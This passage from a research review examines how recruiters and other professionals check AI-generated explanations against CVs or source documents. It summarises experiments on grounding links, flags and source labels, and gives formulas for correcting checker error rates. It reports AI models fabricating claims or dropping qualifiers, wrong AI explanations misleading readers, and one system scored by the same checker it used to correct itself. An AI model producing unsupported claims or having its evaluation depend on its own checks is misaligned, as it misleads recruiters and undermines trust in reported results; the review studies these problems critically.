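Claims can also mislead by omission. Takano had the judge of rewritten CVs check for dropped qualifiers, such as "basic", as a separate category of fabrication. Even a strict entailment test would let a CV change "basic bookkeeping" to "bookkeeping", because the first entails the second, but an employer would read the shorter version as a stronger claim.

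For recruitment, it makes sense to report inferred claims separately from explicitly supported and unsupported ones, much as *TRACER* does. A doctor reviewing a note can usually recognise and judge a medical inference without a label, but a recruiter may know much less about the candidate's trade.

### From flagged claims to an error rate

The share of claims that a checker flags is not the share that are unsupported. If u is the true share, the checker catches a proportion r of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags a proportion f of the others, then

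share flagged = r × u + f × (1 − u)

CuraView's trained model caught 83.5% of planted errors. The generator that plants them alters 40% of sentences by default. If the test set used that rate, the published precision implies that the model also flagged about 13% of unaltered sentences. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found hallucinations in only 1.47% of sentences in clinical summaries. At that rate, the model would flag about 14% of all sentences, and only about one in eleven flagged sentences would contain a hallucination.

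An agency can correct for this by labelling a few hundred of its own claims by hand to estimate r and f. Suppose the checker catches 90% of unsupported claims, wrongly flags 10% of the rest, and flags 26% of all claims. The true share of unsupported claims is then (26 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 20%. The correction holds only while the explanations resemble the hand-labelled ones, so the agency needs to label a new sample if it changes the writing model.

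Checkers are better suited to comparing two versions of a system, because many of their errors affect both versions alike. This no longer holds if one version has used the checker to correct itself. For example, *Grounded Optimization* (2026) describes a CV-rewriting program that removes newly added cloud services with the same function that later counts them, so the count leaves out any that the function misses. The paper warns against treating those results as independent measurements. Takano guarded against a related bias by using a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the CVs.

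Even an error-free checker would only compare an explanation with a CV and a database. It couldn't determine whether the candidate has really done bookkeeping, or whether the bookkeeping entry affected her ranking. It would also give the same score to an explanation that a recruiter can confirm in ten seconds and one that takes ten minutes to confirm.

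## Experiments with people who check

Several experiments have measured how well and how quickly people check generated text. Most participants have been members of the public checking sports reports, medical notes or factual claims, so the results apply only indirectly to recruitment.

### Links to a table

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to compare summaries of basketball games with a table of statistics on the same screen. Each person judged two summaries that displayed SymGen's links from numbers to table cells, and two that looked like ordinary text. Pointing at a linked number showed its field name and highlighted the cell. The researchers timed how long each person took to decide whether a summary agreed with the table, and paid extra for correct answers.

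To plant an error, the researchers took a summary they had checked by hand and replaced a randomly chosen placeholder with one for another field whose value differed by no more than two. In a practice example, the text credits Stephen Curry with 38 points when he scored 37. Pointing at the number shows that 38 is his team's three-point shooting percentage. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing an error.

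| Measure | With links | Without links |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per summary | 1.98 | 2.50 |
| Confidence in the answer (1–5) | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease of deciding (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.63 |

People found errors equally often in both conditions, but links cut the time they took by about a fifth. It is slightly surprising that links didn't improve detection, since they exposed this kind of error directly. Perhaps most people were already comparing every number with the table, because they expected errors and earned money for finding them. If so, links would have saved them some searching but revealed few errors they would otherwise have missed.

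The time saving may not apply to a skill that is missing from a CV. The basketball table held the correct value for every number in the text, so a search could always succeed. If a CV has 60 lines and a skill could be on any of them, a recruiter reads about 30 lines on average to find a skill that is there, but all 60 to establish that one isn't. A link shortens the search for a skill that is there, but a missing skill has no passage to point to, so its link can lead only to the database. A label such as "not found in the CV" would spare the recruiter the search, but only if she trusts the program that searched.

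All the planted errors were also in linked numbers, so the test can't show whether people would notice an invented word between the links.

### Links to a passage

Links into a free-text document are closer to what a recruiter needs. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) tested such links with 20 people, mostly members of a patient and family advisory council. The participants answered questions about doctors' notes, with a GPT-4 summary next to each note. For half of the questions, pointing at a phrase in the summary highlighted the corresponding passage in the note.

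Four of the eight questions were about summaries with real GPT-4 errors, which either contradicted the note or added something it didn't state. Medical experts had corrected the other four summaries. Every question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the person ticked all the right ones and no others.

| Summaries | Correct with links | Correct without links |
|---|---|---|
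| With errors | 70% | 12.5% |
| Corrected by experts | 90% | 75% |

People with links were also faster on the faulty summaries, taking 1.8 minutes per question compared with 2.9. The difference for the corrected summaries could be due to chance.

The 12.5% is surprising because the note was on the screen the whole time. The same people did well without links when the summary was right, so they could evidently read the notes. They seem to have relied on the summary without noticing that it was wrong, although the questions about faulty summaries were also deliberately tricky.

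The difference in tasks may explain why links improved accuracy in the patient study but not in the basketball one. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues told people to look for errors, whereas Kambhamettu and colleagues asked them questions about a patient, and they had to notice the error while answering. A recruiter's task is more like the second, because she reads an explanation to decide whom to call and may not be looking for mistakes.

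This experiment also contains the closest analogue to a record-only item, a phrase with no basis in the note. Such a phrase may have no highlight, which an attentive reader can take as a warning. But Kambhamettu and colleagues pooled these phrases with outright contradictions, whose links can lead to the text that refutes them. The 70% therefore doesn't show how often people notice a missing link, which would be their only clue about bookkeeping.

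Experts judged 129 of 159 links made by the linking program to be completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Most of the wrong links occurred where the summary had an invented claim and the program attached a passage to it instead of leaving the claim unlinked.

### Whether people open the evidence

Links to sources help only the readers who click on them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people clicked on the sources of AI answers only about 7% to 28% of the time. Those sources were on other websites, whereas Warren and colleagues put the evidence one click away in the same window.

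In one experiment, 208 people recruited online assessed eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two evidence documents and had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research.

The researchers varied whether the system's verdict was right, whether its certainty was above or below 50%, and what kind of explanation, if any, people read. One group read the reasons for the verdict, another read what made the system more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the certainty percentage.

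Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. The share who always opened both was 83% in the group with no explanation, 57% among those who read reasons for the verdict, and 55% among those who read about uncertainty. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanations, which quoted or summarised the evidence, often gave people enough to decide with one document or none.

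Opening less evidence did no measurable harm. People accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts when given no explanation, 39% when given reasons for the verdict and 32% when given an account of the uncertainty, differences small enough to be chance. However, participants could choose more research without having to do it, unlike a recruiter, who would have to make the phone call.

An older experiment is more concerning. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 online workers to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. Each of five groups of 16 workers received different help. ChatGPT's explanations, based on Wikipedia passages, gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

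| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people who read ChatGPT's explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 73% for people who read passages, and they took 1.01 minutes per claim rather than 2.53. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than those who saw only the claim.

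The figures also give a break-even point. If explanations are right for a share p of claims, they beat passages on average when

87p + 35(1 − p) > 79p + 54(1 − p),

which holds when p is above about 70%. Current models are right far more often than the ChatGPT of 2023, so on this reasoning their explanations would now have a clear lead in average accuracy. But making errors rarer doesn't help people to recognise the ones that remain, and a better model may make them more convincing.

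Adding the passages to the explanation, with citations from one to the other, helped little. When ChatGPT was wrong, 43% of judgements were correct with both, compared with 54% with passages alone, though that gap is uncertain with 16 people per group. This seems to conflict with the reassuring result from Warren and colleagues. Length may be the reason, as their participants had two documents to read, while those of Si and colleagues had ten paragraphs averaging 188 words. A CV is probably closer in length to the two documents.

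In the study by Si and colleagues, the search failed to retrieve all the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and people who had the retrieved passages judged those claims much less accurately. One participant found nothing about the Bee Gees touring eleven times but still judged that false claim to be true. A recruiter who can't find bookkeeping in a CV may likewise accept the system's claim that it is there.

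### HR managers and a ranking dashboard

The largest experiment with people who work in hiring tested explanations without any documents to check. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 HR managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked three applicants and displayed how well their skills matched the job. Each manager then saw a second version with one of three additions:

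- **Important features** listed what had influenced each applicant's rank, such as expected salary or work experience.
- **"What if?"** described a change that would alter the rank, such as five more years of experience.
- **Ranking criteria** gave the system's general rules, such as a salary below €50,000.

Managers rated each dashboard for qualities such as trustworthiness, transparency and usefulness. They also judged five statements about what it showed, for instance that the person in second place had more suitable skills. They could answer yes, no or "you can't tell".

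All three additions raised the ratings, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on average. The gains were statistically significant only for managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as medium or high. Understanding mostly stayed the same or fell. With the ranking criteria, the average number of correct answers fell in every group, including from 2.68 to 2.20 out of five among managers with medium knowledge. With "What if?", the average fell from 2.93 to 2.36 among those with low knowledge.

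The exception was the list of important features, which raised the score of managers with high knowledge from 1.98 to 3.35. Part of this gain may be due to chance differences between the groups, since comparable managers in the other two groups started at 2.29 and 2.48 and so had less room to improve. Everyone saw the plain dashboard first, so tiredness could explain some of the falls elsewhere.

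The experiment tested whether managers could read a dashboard correctly, not whether they could check that a claim was true. It still suggests a risk in evaluating explanations by asking recruiters whether they find them helpful. An agency could add a list of features and collect better ratings without realizing that its recruiters now understood the ranking less well.

### A label for answers without a source

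In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) came closest to testing a label that tells readers where a text came from. They paired a better and a worse answer to each of 30 questions and asked 21 online workers which answer they trusted more. The workers then saw the same pair with extra information and chose again.

For a third of the questions, this information was a list of supporting passages. For another third, it was a set of links from each statement to its passage, and for the rest, it was a note on how much of the topic the answer covered. When the worse answer came from the model's memory, it was labeled as having no traceable origin or as unsupported by verifiable references.

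Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw the extra information and in 165 afterwards. In 69 cases they switched from the worse answer to the better one. Statement-level links accounted for 27 of these switches, lists of passages for 23 and notes on coverage for 19.

These changes are substantial, but six workers completed every set of questions, supplying 180 of the 300 comparisons. Asking people to reconsider right after showing them new information also invites them to change their minds, and no group chose twice without the new information. Even with it, workers did not prefer the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Some preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

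The label "no traceable origin" also gives people a reason to doubt an answer, whereas an agency would need a label like "from the agency's profile; not found in the CV" for items that have an origin and may well be true. Recruiters might read that label as a warning and drop a good candidate, or as an official endorsement and stop checking. The results from Łajewska and Balog suggest that a label would change what people trust, but they don't show whether this one would raise or lower trust.

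### Doctors who check generated text

There appears to be no published experiment in which recruiters use links or highlights to check an explanation against a CV. A few small studies have tested similar tools with doctors.

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe software that flags sentences in a medical summary that the source may not support, and source sentences that the summary may have wrongly omitted. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, each reviewed 25 documents, which were randomly assigned to appear with or without the flags.

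| Result | With flags | Without flags |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences removed or rewritten | 56% | 47% |
| Omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves | 60.3% | 50.4% |
| Omissions that clinicians or the software marked | 79.0% | 50.4% |
| Minutes per review | 11.3 | 11.4 |

Even with flags, 44% of the unsupported sentences remained. The flags don't account for the extra corrections either, because the clinicians edited flagged sentences no more often than unflagged ones (51% against 58%). A flag that marks a claim as unsupported is much like a "not found in the CV" label, so it is discouraging that three experts seem to have given it so little attention. One of them preferred to rewrite most summaries from scratch.

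The paper's main result for this study is that the share of omissions covered rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but an omission counted as covered if the software marked it, whether or not the clinician agreed. Clinicians themselves highlighted only about half of the flagged sentences. Their own detection rose by ten points, which could be due to chance.

In Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians each answered 19 questions about the medical history of eight heart-failure patients. For some patients they had only the full chart, and for others they also had a generated summary that ended with references to the original notes. The summary made no clear difference to time (9.45 minutes against 10.30) or accuracy (86.7% against 88.1%), but all but one of the physicians still thought it would save them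 time.

Physicians who had a summary relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, apparently without losing accuracy. They valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom to use them, and some suggested showing the source when they pointed at a sentence. Since every summary had references, the study can't separate the effect of the references from that of the summary.

A good draft may not save time for professionals who are responsible for its contents. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated 24 AI-drafted reports as about as good as their own. They reported no significant time savings, because they were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. Links to the sources might help such readers most, since they will check anyway.

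It is harder to tell how much doctors miss when they check without such tools. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes notes from speech, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. *One note in three* (2026) cites a less encouraging comparison by a software vendor. Unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes. But automatic checkers often raise false alarms, and a vendor has an interest in showing that people need them.

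*For the record* also notes that omissions can be especially hard to spot, because a reviewer has to notice that something is missing. A record-only item is easier in one respect, because the explanation names the skill and the recruiter knows what to look for, but she still has to be sure that she hasn't overlooked it.

### Measures that disagree

| Study | Comparison | Accuracy | Time | People's own ratings |
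|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Links to a table or none | Same | 21% less | More confident; task easier |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | Links to passages or none, faulty summaries | Much higher | 38% less | No clear change in confidence |
| Si and colleagues | Explanation or passages | Same on average; lower when the explanation was wrong | 60% less | Less confident |
| Warren and colleagues | Explanation or none, with evidence available | No clear change | Limited to 5 minutes | Explanation more helpful; trust unchanged |
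| Kalff and Simbeck | Explanation added to a dashboard | Mostly the same or lower | Not reported | Higher |
| Łajewska and Balog | Source information or none | Better answer preferred more often | Not reported | Trust was the measure |
| Bedi and colleagues | Flags or none | Slightly more errors corrected; cause unclear | Same | Mixed comments |
| Verma and colleagues | Chart with or without a summary | Same | No clear change | Most expected to save time |

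People's confidence is a poor measure of their accuracy. Links to a table made people more confident but did not help them find more errors, while links to passages raised correct answers from 12.5% to 70% without changing confidence. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who had read passages were more confident than those who had read an explanation, including when they were wrong.

Average accuracy can hide the cases that matter most. If 95% of claims are true, a recruiter who accepts every claim will score 95% and catch none of the false ones. Any test of links should therefore report separately how often people accept false claims and how often they reject true ones. Rejecting true claims is a particular risk with record-only items.

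Counting how often people open the evidence shows whether they use the link at all. It is a less useful measure of success, since Warren and colleagues found a large difference in opening but none in how often people accepted wrong verdicts. They also found that people who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less (a correlation of −0.29) and the explanations more (0.26). These correlations are modest and don't prove that trust reduces checking, but they are a reason not to treat higher trust as an improvement in itself.

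None of these experiments measured the consequences of a decision, such as a patient's treatment or a new employee's performance. The 30-person recruitment study scored people's choices but did not measure how grounding affected them.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of the studies varied whether a claim appeared only in a structured record, or whether a label identified the record as the claim's source. Kambhamettu and colleagues included claims that the document didn't support, and Łajewska and Balog labelled whole answers as untraceable, but neither team used claims that came from a second, legitimate source.

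Removing the bookkeeping line from some of the CVs, as suggested earlier, would test the effect of an item that appears only in the database record. To test a label as well, the researchers could give some of the recruiters who see these CVs an explanation that says the skill comes from the database and isn't in the CV. They would also have to make the database right for some candidates and wrong for others, to tell whether a recruiter who trusted or rejected the skill had made a mistake.

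The most informative outcome would be whether recruiters then shortlist the candidate, reject her, or phone to ask. If a label raised the share who phone from 50% to 70%, the researchers would need about 90 recruiters for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, assuming one case per person. Fewer recruiters would be enough if each judged several cases, but they would soon guess the experiment's purpose.

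### From the laboratory to the agency

Experiments like these are good at isolating causes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues changed only whether the links were visible, so the links probably explain the half-minute saving. The result from Si and colleagues is similarly good evidence that a wrong explanation can mislead people who would have done better without it, and recruiters are probably susceptible too.

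The size of any effect in the workplace is much less certain. In the basketball test, about half of the summaries contained an error, and the participants knew that errors were likely. A recruiter who finds nothing wrong in her first fifty explanations will probably check the next one less carefully. None of these studies followed people for months, so they can't show whether recruiters would keep using links after the novelty wore off.

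Practice can also change the results. The physicians in the study by Verma and colleagues spent 12.5 minutes on their first patient and 8.6 on their last, a far bigger difference than having a summary made. The benefit of a summary also varied widely between physicians. Similarly, links may help a new recruiter a lot but do almost nothing for an experienced colleague who can skim a CV in thirty seconds.

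Professionals also have options that the participants lacked. A recruiter can phone the candidate, ask the consultant who entered the skill, or recall that the database has been wrong before. But she may have little time to check if she has forty other candidates to review that afternoon and a client who wants a name by five.
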